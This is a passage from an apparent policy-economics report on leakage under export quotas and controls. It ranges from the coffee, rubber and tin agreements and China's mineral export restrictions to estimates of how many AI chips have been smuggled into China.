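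Indonesia is the clearest case. Its sales to non-members rose from about 117,000 bags in 1979/80 to almost 2.6 million in 1984/85, nearly as much as its share of the basic quota would have let it sell to members. Sales to non-members by the French-speaking African exporters fell from 822,000 bags to 101,000 over the same period. The discounts came from countries whose production had outgrown their quotas rather than from exporters in general.

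Herrmann's results suggest that leakage explains little of the near doubling of the non-member share in the table. He used an econometric model of the world market to estimate what would have happened in 1982 and 1983 without quotas. By this estimate, the quotas reduced members' imports by 268,000 tonnes a year, or 7.4 per cent, and raised non-members' imports by only 9,000 tonnes, or 1.5 per cent. About 3 per cent of the reduction thus reappeared as extra consumption in non-member countries. The quotas lowered the non-member price by an estimated 10 per cent over the two years, but people there did not drink much more coffee in response.

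### Tourist coffee

Traders bought some of the coffee sold to non-members at a discount and shipped it back into the quota market under false papers. People in the trade called it tourist coffee.

The practice began in the 1960s, when the agreement exempted sales to 33 "new markets", including Japan and the Soviet bloc, to encourage people there to drink coffee. Liberia, Morocco and Aruba soon appeared in trade statistics as large coffee exporters, though Morocco and Aruba grow no coffee. The 1968 agreement required exporters to mark bags with the words "New Markets" and made them responsible for where the coffee ended up. If coffee came back from a new market, the Organization deducted the amount from the exporter's quota.

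The incentive to smuggle coffee returned with the discounts of the 1980s. At Herrmann's average prices for 1983, a trader could buy a tonne for $1,739 outside the quota market and sell it inside for $2,787. Ignoring the costs of freight, forged documents and fines, the trader could lose more than a third of shipments to customs and still break even.

Nobody knows how much tourist coffee reached member countries. Pieterse and Silvis cite estimates of 3 million bags, about 5 per cent of exports to members in 1984/85. Lower estimates put it at no more than 3 to 4 per cent of quota sales. These amounts are small compared with total trade but large compared with what the quotas withheld. Three to four per cent of members' imports in Herrmann's data is 100,000 to 133,000 tonnes, and 3 million bags weigh 180,000 tonnes. Herrmann's figure for the reduction is 268,000 tonnes, which gives a leakage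 rate of 37 to 67 per cent. If the import statistics already included the tourist coffee, the quotas must have withheld that much more than Herrmann's figure, and the rate falls to between 27 and 40 per cent.

These numbers are rough, because the estimates of tourist coffee may not refer to the same years as Herrmann's model. Still, by these numbers, leakage through smuggling was about ten times higher than leakage through non-members' own consumption. The choice of denominator also matters for AI chips, because a smuggled quantity that is small relative to Nvidia's worldwide sales can be a large share of what the controls keep from China.

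### What the quotas did to prices

Even with this leakage, the quotas raised prices. Herrmann estimates that members paid 30 per cent more in 1982 and 1983 than they would have in a free market. The estimate depends heavily on the period, falling from 47 per cent in the first year to 17 per cent in the second.

Igami's larger estimate, in the Journal of Industrial Economics, is that the agreement kept prices 75 per cent above the Cournot-competitive level from 1965 to 1989. That level is the price when each exporting country chooses its own volume independently. He also estimates that the agreement transferred about $12 billion a year from consumers to exporting countries. This is more than the $10.4 billion that exporting members earned from all coffee sales in an average year of Herrmann's data, so the two studies must be using dollars of different years, averaging over different periods,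 or both. Both find that the agreement raised prices, and neither suggests that leakage made the quotas ineffective.

Coffee held back under a quota can still reach the market later. *Impact of the International Coffee Agreement's Export Quota System* (Akiyama and Varangis, 1989) describes a model of the world market, built at the World Bank to find out which producing countries gained from the quotas and which lost. According to Jarvis's summary of the 1990 version, quotas raised prices while they were in force but may have lowered average prices over the whole period. Exporters accumulated stocks when quotas applied and sold them when the quotas lapsed. An estimate of leakage that covers only the quota period misses these later sales.

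In a 1999 working paper, Bohman and Jarvis find that the quotas lowered the price paid to coffee growers in most producing countries, and that governments and the exporters who held quota rights captured most of what growers lost. The low domestic prices probably helped the quotas last, because they discouraged growers in member countries from planting more coffee while world prices were high.

Jarvis calculates that Brazil's export quota was worth about $635 million a year from 1981 to 1988, based on the difference between what its coffee could earn in the two markets. Exporters and officials competed for this money, and Brazil gave part of it to foreign importers through tax rebates. Jarvis concludes that Brazil did not gain from the agreement as it had believed. He also cites earlier work he co-wrote on Indonesia, which estimated that the losses from similar competition exceeded anything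 the country could have gained from the quotas. A government that hands out rights under any cap, including one on computing power, can expect similar competition.

### Why the coffee agreement failed

Herrmann estimates that every exporting member of the coffee agreement earned more by staying than it would have by leaving, since a country that left would have had to sell all its coffee at the non-member price. Large importing members also did better by staying, because leaving would have pushed up the non-member price. Twelve smaller importing members would have gained by leaving. Non-member importers gained a total of about $140 million a year from the agreement.

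This last gain caused the most resentment, because communist countries were now getting cheap coffee under an agreement that Washington had supported to contain communism. An American official put the benefit to the Eastern bloc at about $110 million a year. American negotiators also suspected exporters of delaying deliveries to members while they sought deals with non-members. The export totals offer little evidence of this, although Pieterse and Silvis think it may have been true of particular types of coffee.

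In April 1985 the Organization's board ruled again that non-members had to pay at least as much as members. The gap between the two prices narrowed at first. It would have closed anyway in February 1986, when a drought in Brazil drove prices up and temporarily ended the quotas. The gap became a problem again once quotas returned in 1987.

In their 1990 article in the European Review of Agricultural Economics, Bohman and Jarvis studied proposed reforms that would have ended the discounts. One option was to extend quotas to the non-member market. In their model, many exporters should have opposed this unless they received a large share of that market. For a country like Indonesia, the non-member market was the one place where it could sell whatever it grew, and new quotas based on past exports might have closed it. Exporters could not agree to end the discounts, and importers would not renew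 the agreement while the discounts continued. The negotiations broke down in July 1989. Bohman and Jarvis concluded that any future quotas would probably depend on importers accepting the discounts.

Trade leakage therefore helped to end the agreement by setting its members against one another, rather than by undoing its effect on prices. Members were just as divided over their shares of the main quota. In 1986 seven exporters had asked for larger shares, and the importing countries sided with them, partly because Brazil's harvests were unreliable. Brazil refused to accept a smaller share. Buyers were also turning to milder coffees, and exporters could not easily supply more of those under quotas based on past exports.

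Falling demand is a weaker explanation because, although Americans were drinking less coffee per person, world exports rose by 29 per cent between 1976/77 and 1984/85. Galiani and colleagues offer a political explanation, that the United States stopped supporting commodity cartels once the Cold War was over. The timing only partly fits, since American officials were complaining about the agreement by 1985 and the talks failed four months before the Berlin Wall fell. The easing of the Cold War better explains why Washington would not make concessions to save the agreement than why the dispute arose.

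The Organization's average price fell from $1.34 a pound in the five years before the collapse to $0.77 in the five years after it. Igami attributes four-fifths of the decline to the end of the agreement, which is further evidence that the quotas had been keeping prices up.

In September 1993, exporters tried once more, without the importers. Twenty-eight countries that grew nearly 90 per cent of the world's coffee agreed to hold back part of the coffee they had ready for export. Market analysts predicted that members would cheat, yet the price rose from under 70 cents to over a dollar a pound by May 1994. Foli, writing soon afterwards, doubted that the plan could keep prices stable in the long run.

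### Rubber: the Stevenson scheme

The British government restricted rubber exports from Malaya and Ceylon (now Sri Lanka) from November 1922 to November 1928. Rubber had fallen to around 15 cents a pound in New York after the First World War, and many plantations were losing money. A committee under Sir James Stevenson recommended giving each producer a standard output based on its 1920 production. The producer could export a percentage of that standard at a low duty and paid a prohibitive duty on anything more. The percentage began at 60 and moved every quarter with the London price.

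British territories produced about 70 per cent of the world's rubber at the time, and the Dutch East Indies (now Indonesia) produced most of the rest. The Dutch government declined to take part, but Britain went ahead anyway. As demand for car tyres grew, the restriction worked well for a while, and the New York price passed $1.20 a pound in July 1925.

Dutch rubber exports more than doubled between 1922 and 1927, and the Dutch share of the world total rose from about a quarter to nearly two-fifths. Much of the growth came from smallholders in Sumatra and Borneo, whom the British had underestimated. They had planted rubber trees among their other crops in the 1910s, and many of the trees were now mature. When the price rose, smallholders only had to start tapping them, so supply grew much sooner than if they had needed to plant new trees, which take five to seven years to be ready for tapping.

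Not all of this growth counts as leakage. Trees planted before 1920 would have matured without the scheme, and their owners would have tapped some of them even at a lower price. The new planting of the mid-1920s is easier to attribute to the scheme, but those trees produced their first rubber around 1930, after the scheme had ended, and added to a glut in which the price fell to about 3 cents. A quota can cause production leakage that no one can measure while the quota is in force.

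Britain had no way to make buyers refuse Dutch rubber. In the United States, the largest buyer, Commerce Secretary Herbert Hoover denounced the scheme and urged Americans to use less rubber. Manufacturers recycled more old rubber, and Firestone began planting in Liberia and Ford in Brazil. The new plantations came too late to matter before 1928, but recycling reduced demand for new rubber within a few years.

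In April 1928 the British government announced that it would end the restrictions in November. The scheme failed mainly because British growers were limiting their output to support a high price that benefited their competitors more each year. Recycling and American hostility also made it less profitable. Some rubber was smuggled out of Malaya, but the amount was small compared with the Dutch expansion. Demand had not collapsed, and the world was using far more rubber than in 1922. When Britain, the Netherlands and other governments restricted rubber again in 1934, the agreement included the Dutch East Indies.

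### Tin: a floor price that outsiders could sell at

The International Tin Council, set up in 1956, had both producing and consuming countries as members. Under its last agreement, which began in 1982, its main producing members were Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Bolivia, Brazil and the United States stayed out. A manager ran a buffer stock for the Council, buying tin when the price approached an agreed floor and selling it when the price approached a ceiling. If buying was not enough, the Council could also limit members' exports.

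By 1983 the International Tin Council had ordered producing members to cut exports by almost 40 per cent, and its buffer stock manager was still having to buy tin. Demand had weakened as drinks companies switched to aluminium cans, makers of steel cans replaced some of the tin with lacquers, and industry recycled more.

Brazil was meanwhile opening rich new deposits in the Amazon. Its mine output rose from about 7,000 tonnes in 1980 to about 26,000 in 1985, and its share of world output from about 3 per cent to more than a tenth. Producers inside the agreement got round its limits through smugglers, who carried tin ore out of Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia, much of it to Singapore, which had no tin mines. No reliable count of this trade leakage exists.

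A floor price makes production leakage especially expensive. Under an ordinary quota, extra output from outsiders lowers the price, which discourages new mines and leads buyers to use more. Neither happens when a floor stops the price from falling. Brazilian miners could sell every tonne at the price the Council was defending, and the manager had to take an equivalent amount off the market. At £8,000 to £9,000 a tonne, the increase in Brazil's annual output between 1980 and 1985 would have cost him roughly £150 million to £170 million a year.

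The Tin Council's buffer stock manager borrowed from banks and metal brokers, and made large purchases for future delivery. His finances worsened in 1985, when the pound rose against the dollar. The Council had set its floor price in Malaysian currency, so the floor was now worth less in pounds, and so was the tin that secured his loans. On 24 October 1985 he ran out of money. The London Metal Exchange stopped trading tin, the Council's debts turned out to be about £900 million, and the price of tin roughly halved over the following months.

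Falling demand, smuggling and new mines each left more tin for the manager to buy. He could have bought less if the members had agreed to lower the floor, but they did not, because a lower floor would have hurt their own high-cost mines. Neither smuggling nor Brazil alone therefore explains the collapse. Brazil kept expanding after the price fell, and by the end of the decade it was the world's largest tin producer. Some of its mines would evidently have opened without the Council's support, although the high price probably brought them into production sooner, so not all of Brazil's growth should be counted as leakage.

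## Export restrictions by dominant suppliers: rare earths, gallium and satellites

Rare earths are 17 metals with very similar chemistry, used in magnets, catalysts, lasers and polishing powders. China produced 97 per cent of the world's supply in 2009, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *An Economic Assessment of China’s Rare Earth Policy*. This was a larger share than Brazil ever held of the coffee trade.

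A supplier this dominant faces few outside producers who can expand. If outsiders make 3 per cent of output, the leakage formula gives leakage of only 7 per cent, using the elasticities from the earlier commodity example (1 for supply, 0.4 for demand). The American position in AI chips is closer to this than to that of coffee, rubber or tin suppliers. But the formula leaves out smuggling, and outsiders' share can grow.

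### China's rare earth quotas

In July 2010 China cut its rare earth export quota for the year to 30,258 tonnes, 40 per cent less than in 2009, according to the metals news service SMM (*China Cuts 2010 Rare Earth Export Quota 40 pct*, 2010). In September shipments to Japan reportedly stopped during a dispute over maritime boundaries.

Exports fell by much less than the quota. Exporters had used only 66 per cent of their quota in 2008 and 53 per cent in 2009, according to Dacha Capital figures cited by Andrew Erickson (2019). Customs recorded 39,813 tonnes of exports in 2010, far above the new quota and only slightly less than in 2009. AJOT's *China 2010 rare earth exports slip, value rockets* suggests that some of these exports left early in 2010 under unused 2009 quotas.

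Buyers nevertheless expected a shortage and paid higher prices. The value of China's exports rose from $310 million to $940 million, according to Fierce Wireless' *China triples rare earth export income*, so the average price per tonne more than tripled. Outside China, the prices of several rare earths peaked in mid-2011 at over ten times their early-2010 level, then lost most of the increase by the end of 2012.

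The restrictions also made it profitable to smuggle rare earths out of China, where they were cheaper than abroad. Illegal mines supplied part of this trade. The best evidence comes from comparing China's export records with other countries' import records, as a 2012 white paper from China's State Council did. Foreign customs recorded 35 to 59 per cent more rare earths arriving from China in 2006–2008 than Chinese customs recorded leaving, and more than twice as much in 2011. This comparison misses rare earths that smugglers declared as another product to both Chinese and foreign customs.

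Montgomery, writing for an investment news site, puts rare earth smuggling at more than 40,000 tonnes. That seems too high, because adding the legal exports of 2010 brings the total to 80,000 tonnes, which is probably more than all the factories outside China were using.

By 2012 the quota had stopped limiting exports. Legal shipments in the first half of that year were 4,908 tonnes, against a full-year quota of 31,130 tonnes. *China’s rare earth exports plunge by over 40%* (2012) cites smuggling and weak demand as the main causes. Demand was weak partly because users had adapted. Oil refiners put less lanthanum in their catalysts, glass polishers recycled cerium, and magnet makers found ways to use less dysprosium. These changes took less time than opening a mine, and they reduced the harm that the quota could do. They do not count as leakage, because nobody supplied the missing metal.

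Two mines outside China did open. The Australian company Lynas began processing ore from Mount Weld at a plant in Malaysia in late 2012, and the American company Molycorp restarted the Mountain Pass mine in California, which had stopped mining in 2002. Both companies had planned their projects before the price rose and reached full-scale production after it had collapsed. Molycorp filed for bankruptcy in 2015. Lynas survived with help from Japanese lenders who wanted a source outside China.

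In March 2012 the United States, the European Union and Japan complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) about the controls. *China has ‘paid a big price’ for its rare earth industry* reports that Chinese officials replied that the controls were meant to limit pollution, not to raise prices. A WTO panel ruled against China in March 2014, and the Appellate Body upheld the result in August. Both rejected conservation as a justification for quotas that limited foreign buyers to favour domestic industry. China ended the quotas at the start of 2015 and the export duties a few months later. By the time of the ruling, exporters had left part of their quota unused for several years.

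### Why refining stayed in China

China's share of rare earth mining has since fallen to 69 per cent, but it still does about 90 per cent of the processing, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the AI supply chain.

Rare earths occur together in the same ore, and their similar chemistry makes them hard to separate. A refinery dissolves the ore in acid and passes the solution through hundreds of tanks of solvent, each of which shifts the mixture slightly towards one metal. Engineers have to tune the plant to the ore, which can take years. The process also leaves acidic and often radioactive waste. China had already paid for its plants, trained its engineers and tolerated the pollution.

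A new mine abroad could therefore strengthen Chinese refining. After Molycorp failed, the next owner of Mountain Pass reopened the mine but for years sent its concentrate to China for separation. China has also made its methods harder to copy by banning exports of the technology for extracting and separating rare earths. In December 2023 it extended the ban to the technology for making rare earth magnets, of which it produces 93 per cent, according to *China's mineral export restrictions* (Wachtmeister, 2025).

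*Cross-Border Ownership and Input Access* (2026) simulates a rule that stops overseas mines from sending lithium ore to China. In the simulation, ore becomes cheaper outside China because miners lose their main customers, but refined lithium becomes more expensive because refineries elsewhere cannot process all the extra ore. The model holds refining capacity fixed, so it describes the first years of such a rule rather than its final effect.

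China restricted exports again in April 2025, requiring licences for seven rare earths and for magnets that contain them. Magnet exports dropped by 73 per cent in May. In June the United States and China agreed to speed up licensing, and in July and August exports were above their earlier average. The restriction had worked as a bargaining tool before anyone could build an alternative supply.

### Gallium, germanium and antimony

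China began licensing exports of gallium and germanium on 1 August 2023, and of antimony in September 2024. Gallium is used in radio and power chips, germanium in infrared lenses and optical fibre, and antimony in flame retardants, batteries and ammunition. The licences did not officially single out any country, but shipments of gallium and germanium to the United States and the Netherlands stopped immediately, according to the Chinese customs data that Wachtmeister uses. On 3 December 2024, a day after Washington tightened its chip controls, China formally banned exports of all three metals to the United States, including shipments through third countries.

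Antimony was soon reaching the United States through third countries. Between December 2024 and April 2025, the United States imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico, nearly as much as in the previous three years combined, according to *How U.S. buyers of critical minerals bypass China’s export ban* (2025), a Reuters investigation carried by BNN Bloomberg. Neither country mines much antimony, and each has a single smelter. Both were among the top three buyers of Chinese antimony in those months. The Thai subsidiary of one Chinese producer shipped at least 3,366 tonnes to the United States between December and May, about 27 times as much as a year earlier. Its customer was a Texas firm that had previously bought from the Chinese parent.

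These figures allow a rough leakage rate. China had supplied about two-thirds of American antimony oxide imports, or some 9,000 tonnes in 2023. At the pace of those five months, Thailand and Mexico would ship about 9,200 tonnes a year, compared with perhaps 1,300 before. If all of the increase was Chinese, the leakage rate through these two countries alone was about 0.85. (It falls to 0.7 if the customs figures give the weight of the oxide rather than of the antimony in it.)

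Beijing responded in May 2025 with a campaign against smuggling and transhipment. Wachtmeister finds that China's recorded exports of antimony oxide to all countries were close to zero from that month. A dominant exporter can close third-country routes by selling to almost nobody, but it then loses its legal trade, and a ban on one destination becomes more like a quota on total exports.

Gallium is worth far more per kilogram and is easier to hide. Levi Parker, who runs the American firm Gallant Metals, told Reuters that he gets about 200 kilograms a month from China. Shippers relabel it as iron, zinc or art supplies and send it through another Asian country. His imports come to about 2.4 tonnes a year, not far below the roughly 3 tonnes of gallium metal that the United States bought directly from China before the controls. He would like 500 kilograms a month, but larger shipments might attract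 attention.

The US Geological Survey's annual import figures, from Klochko (2026), in *Antimony*, Schnebele (2026), in *Gallium*, and Tolcin (2026), in *Germanium*, differ sharply between the metals:

| US imports | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antimony oxide (tonnes) | 14,000 | 24,000 | 39,000 |
| Gallium metal (kg) | 11,400 | 11,000 | 25,000 |
| Germanium metal (kg) | 22,000 | 21,000 | 7,000 |
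| Germanium dioxide (kg) | 14,000 | 11,000 | 17,000 |

American buyers got more antimony and gallium under the ban than before it. Companies, and perhaps the government, were probably stockpiling antimony, because apparent consumption more than doubled between 2023 and 2025 while the price rose from $5.49 to $25 a pound. Some of the antimony came from other countries that mine and smelt it. Most of the 25,000 kilograms of gallium that Americans imported, however, probably began as Chinese metal, because Japan and Russia, the only other primary producers, made only about 9,000 kilograms between them in 2025. The Chinese gallium probably arrived from old stocks, as recycled scrap or through a third country.

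The ban on germanium was more effective. Imports of the metal fell by two-thirds, which Tolcin attributes to the ban. Imports of germanium dioxide rose, but she thinks this was probably because buyers wanted to import Canadian material before possible tariffs. Counting both forms, American imports in 2025 were a third lower than in 2023. In July 2025, Reuters had expected imports of all three metals to match or exceed their earlier levels.

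### Prices inside and outside China

The price of gallium in China rose from $240 a kilogram in June 2023 to $420 in October 2024, according to the USGS's *Gallium* (2025). The Chinese price later fell, but the price in Europe kept rising and by late 2025 had peaked at 365 per cent above its level before the controls. Wachtmeister finds this gap hard to explain, since almost all gallium comes from China. He suggests that buyers were competing for the small stocks already abroad.

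In November 2025, China suspended the ban on sales to the United States for a year as part of a trade truce, and on 24 November 2026 it extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Exporters still need licences, and a separate ban on sales to American military users remains in force, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

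After the suspension, antimony prices fell while gallium prices kept rising. Antimony in Europe rose from about $23 a kilogram in August 2024 to $63 in mid-2025, then fell to about $27 in 2026, according to S&P Global's *Antimony Market Report* (2026). By September 2026, gallium and germanium both cost 9 to 10 times as much as in 2023, according to Kitco's *Niche metals test West’s resilience to Chinese export curbs* (2026).

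China's share of production probably explains much of the difference. China mines about a third of the world's antimony but makes 99 per cent of its primary gallium, so gallium buyers had almost no other source while licences remained scarce. Gallium prices also rose because demand from AI and telecommunications was growing and a conflict in the Middle East had disrupted the aluminium industry, which produces gallium as a by-product (Tom's Hardware's *Chip material prices double* (2026)).

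Tungsten, for which China began requiring export licences in February 2025, has the widest gap between prices inside and outside China for which good figures exist. In October 2026 a tungsten compound cost $278 a kilogram in Rotterdam and $74 in China, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *Western tungsten prices nearly quadruple China's* (2026). The European price was 3.74 times the Chinese price, up from an average of 1.24 times between 2021 and mid-2025. Traders would have closed most of this gap if they could smuggle tungsten cheaply in significant quantities.

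### American satellites and the "ITAR-free" alternative

American companies had 63 per cent of the world market for satellite manufacturing in 1996–98. In 1999, after inquiries into whether American firms had helped China to improve its rockets, Congress moved control of satellite exports from the Commerce Department to the State Department. This put satellites and their parts under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the rules for weapons exports. Foreign satellites with American parts also fell under these rules, and in practice could not be launched from China.

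By 2002–05 the American share was 41 per cent, according to CSIS's *The Myth of ITAR-Free*. The French company Alcatel Space, later Thales Alenia Space, began marketing satellites with no ITAR-covered parts in 2002. Its share of the market rose from about 10 per cent in 1998 to over 20 per cent in 2004, according to The Space Review, an online magazine. Indonesia's Indosat ordered one of these satellites, Palapa-D, for launch on a Chinese rocket in 2009. An executive at Com Dev, a supplier, told Satellite Today's *ITAR* (2008) that his company had reduced its use of American parts because licences took too long.

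Only part of this was leakage. When Alcatel sold satellites to Chinese customers or for Chinese launches, it replaced American sales that the US government meant to prevent. But American manufacturers also lost orders from customers elsewhere who only wanted to avoid the paperwork. Those orders were a cost of the controls rather than leakage, because the government did not want to withhold satellites from those customers.

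The cost of the controls is still disputed. William Reinsch, who had run export controls at the Commerce Department, said in Satellite Today's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011) that the market share was "permanently lost". The Aerospace Industries Association reported a steeper fall in the US share of satellite sales than CSIS did, from 75 per cent in 1995 to 25 per cent in 2005. Its members said the regulations cost them $20.8 billion a year, according to Issue Number One, a news site at the City University of New York. World revenue from satellite manufacturing was only $11.8 billion in 1998, so either the members' figure must cover much more than satellites or they exaggerated.

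The Space Review's more careful estimate includes contracts that American firms lost in China and three to six contracts lost elsewhere, for a total of $2.5 billion to $6 billion from 1999 to the mid-2000s. Losing 22 percentage points of a $10 billion market costs $2.2 billion a year, or $11 billion over five years. On these figures, the controls caused about a quarter to a half of the decline.

The decline had other possible causes. World revenue had dropped below $10 billion in 1999, before the new rules could have had much effect, and a few orders can change revenue sharply in a market that has so few each year. Satellite Today (2000) concluded that it might be impossible to say how much of the decline the controls caused.

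For years, some of the European satellites that looked like backfill depended on American components. In 2013 the American electronics firm Aeroflex agreed to pay $8 million to settle State Department charges over unlicensed exports. Some of its parts had gone into satellites that Thales Alenia Space was selling as ITAR-free. Thales Alenia Space blamed suppliers for misclassifying the parts and stopped using the label.

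### CoCom and the test of foreign availability

During the Cold War, the United States tried to prevent this kind of replacement by getting other potential suppliers to join its controls. Most NATO members and Japan coordinated their controls through CoCom, an informal committee that, according to the National Academies, aimed to deny technology to the Soviet bloc or at least delay its arrival. The allies often set looser limits than Washington, according to IATP's *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse*, so European or Japanese companies could still make sales that the United States had refused to allow.

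US regulations therefore included a test of "foreign availability". According to GAO, the audit office of Congress, a control had lost its purpose if a foreign product was comparable in quality, free of US export controls, actually obtainable by the Soviet bloc, and available in quantities large enough for the bloc's military needs. The Heritage Foundation's *A Need for Tighter Controls on High Tech Exports* called for stricter controls but accepted that controlling a product served no purpose when a truly comparable one was freely available.

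The Commerce Department found the test difficult to apply. Its assessments took 16 months on average, rather than the 90 days envisaged in the law, and some were still unfinished after 47 months, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1988).

A larger weakness is that the test covers only what the target country can buy today. In 1999 a European satellite would have failed the third condition because it contained American parts. Three years later Alcatel was advertising one that seemed to pass, which it had redesigned because of the controls. Quantity matters just as much. In 2023 a buyer could have got gallium from Japan or Russia, but not enough to replace Chinese supply.

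### How soon outside supply appeared

| Restriction | Supplier's share at the start | First new outside supply |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites, 1999 | 63% | 3 years |
| Rare earths, 2010 | 97% | 2–3 years |
| Gallium, 2023 | about 99% | pilot production after 3 years |
| Antimony, 2024 | about a third of mining, 63% of refining | about 2 years |

The quick responses relied on facilities that already existed. Alcatel had a satellite factory and needed different parts, Molycorp had an old mine, and antimony buyers could turn to smelters in several countries. Two new projects should raise antimony smelting capacity outside China and Russia from about 33,000 tonnes in 2025 to 58,000 tonnes by the end of 2026. S&P Global still expects this capacity to fall about 27 per cent short of demand outside China in 2030.

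Gallium is the exception, because three years of rising prices have not revived production in the countries that gave it up. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all stopped primary production between 2013 and 2016, though some of their old capacity still nominally exists. Refiners recover gallium from the liquid left over from making alumina, so they need an alumina plant as well as a recovery line, and gallium alone earns too little to justify the plant. China can also make 1.6 million kilograms a year but made only 900,000 in 2025, so it could flood the market and ruin a new producer. Investors remember Molycorp, the American rare earth miner that went bankrupt after prices fell, and a consultant at CRU told Reuters that new projects will probably need government price floors.

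If all eight announced projects succeed, gallium supply from outside China could grow from about 5 tonnes to 386 tonnes by 2030. Buyers outside China would still depend on China for 65 per cent of their gallium, because demand is growing too. Germanium refineries outside China could cover about 48 per cent of demand there by then.

In each mineral case, refining has been harder to replace than mining. Rare earth mines opened outside China within three years, but more than a decade later China still did nearly all of the separation. Gallium has no mining stage of its own that producers elsewhere could take over first. For satellites, specialised electronics were harder to replace than assembly.

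## Customs records and court cases: AI chips diverted through third countries

AI chips that reach China through Malaysia are harder to trace than antimony that reaches the United States through Thailand, because the antimony appears in American import statistics. Customs codes do not distinguish servers with Blackwell chips from ordinary servers, and smugglers often declare the Blackwell servers as something else.

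Researchers estimate the number of smuggled chips in several ways. They can add up the known cases and divide by the share of smuggling that is detected. If investigators have found 100,000 smuggled chips and a quarter of all smuggling is detected, the total is 400,000. They can also multiply the number of sellers in the destination market by the number of chips a typical seller sells in a year. Researchers can check both estimates against trade statistics.

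### Known cases and the detection rate

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines a count of known cases with an estimate based on sellers in China. Its median estimate is that the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's computing power and 3 per cent of the world's. The estimate covers only hardware that entered China, not chips that Chinese firms rent abroad.

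The case count starts from twelve allegations in indictments and press investigations, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents (H100e). Two of the allegations account for about nine-tenths of that total. One is the indictment of people linked to the server maker Supermicro, over servers worth $2.5 billion (141,000 H100e). The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US agencies suspect of diverting chips (111,000 H100e). Only one entry, for 1,776 H100s, is marked as supported by a plea deal.

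Press reports say Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, which leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for. Those chips may be in China, but they could also be in storage or with a lawful buyer elsewhere. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

Epoch AI discounts both cases. It allows for between half and all of the Supermicro servers to have reached China, and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips. It also takes the reports to be about 80 per cent accurate overall. The middle of each range leaves roughly 150,000 H100e, and dividing this by the detection rate gives a simplified version of the model:

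| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,500,000 |
| 25% | 600,000 |
| 60% | 250,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

The full simulation of the case-based estimate has a median of 530,000 and a 90 per cent interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Nearly all of that spread comes from one assumption, whose range Epoch AI gives as 10 to 80 per cent in its main text but 10 to 60 per cent in a note.

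The median detection rate, about 25 per cent, is based on other crimes. Epoch AI cites rates of 25 per cent for tax evasion and 33 per cent for corporate fraud, which it considers better comparisons than drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender exposes earlier shipments. That seems reasonable, but no evidence about chips supports the median rate. In the simplified calculation, that rate implies that another 450,000 H100e went undetected. This would take three more schemes as large as the one prosecutors allege at Supermicro, or a great many small ones.

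The rate could be higher or lower. Large orders attract attention, and one broker's order for 2,400 chips led to an inspection by Nvidia staff. But BIS had about $55 million a year to enforce all its export controls, while smugglers probably made about $140 million from three reported cases, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a paper from the Center for a New American Security.

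### Counting sellers in China

The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors of restricted chips in China in 2024, and The New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell them. Epoch AI assumes there were between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024 and between 20 and 200 in 2025. It generally assumes that each sold between 204 and 12,000 chips a year.

Combining these ranges gives between 8,000 and 1.8 million chips for 2024. Their geometric midpoints, about 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each, give 120,000. Epoch AI raises the ceiling per seller to 40,000 chips a year for April to July 2025, when US rules blocked sales of the H20 and a single seller reportedly moved almost $400 million of chips. It then adds an allowance for companies that arrange their own smuggling, which journalists cannot find because they have no need to advertise. The resulting median estimate is 700,000 H100e,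 with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

The seller-based and case-based medians are fairly close partly because they share evidence. Five of the twelve cases also appear on the list of sales inside China, and some of the $1 billion of chips that the Financial Times found on sale in mid-2025 may have been in the servers described in the Supermicro indictment. Epoch AI averages the two sets of simulated results, which narrows the interval but is justified only if the errors in the two estimates are largely independent. Since a handful of newspapers supplied much of the evidence for both, the interval should probably be wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

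### Two other estimates

CNAS estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It modelled shell companies that buy small lots from resellers, and front companies that operate as cloud providers, buy in bulk and re-export some of the chips. It also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls this data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers may exaggerate their stock, and several can advertise the same server.

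*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, uses the CNAS figure for 2024 and adds a simulation for 2025. The table gives medians in H100e with 90 per cent intervals, in the format Epoch AI uses to compare them.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
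| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Much of the disagreement is about which chips the smugglers carried. Epoch AI estimates only 23 per cent more chips than the other two combined, but 47 per cent more computing power, because it thinks about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were fast Blackwells. ChinaTalk's total is also slightly too high, even under its own assumptions, because it counts all 140,000 of the CNAS chips as H100s, although about a third were slower A100s. Correcting this would reduce the total from 452,000 to about 415,000.

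The three estimates support one another less than the table might suggest, because ChinaTalk builds on CNAS and Epoch AI borrowed part of its seller model from CNAS. The estimates also change as new cases become public. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Supermicro indictment appeared.

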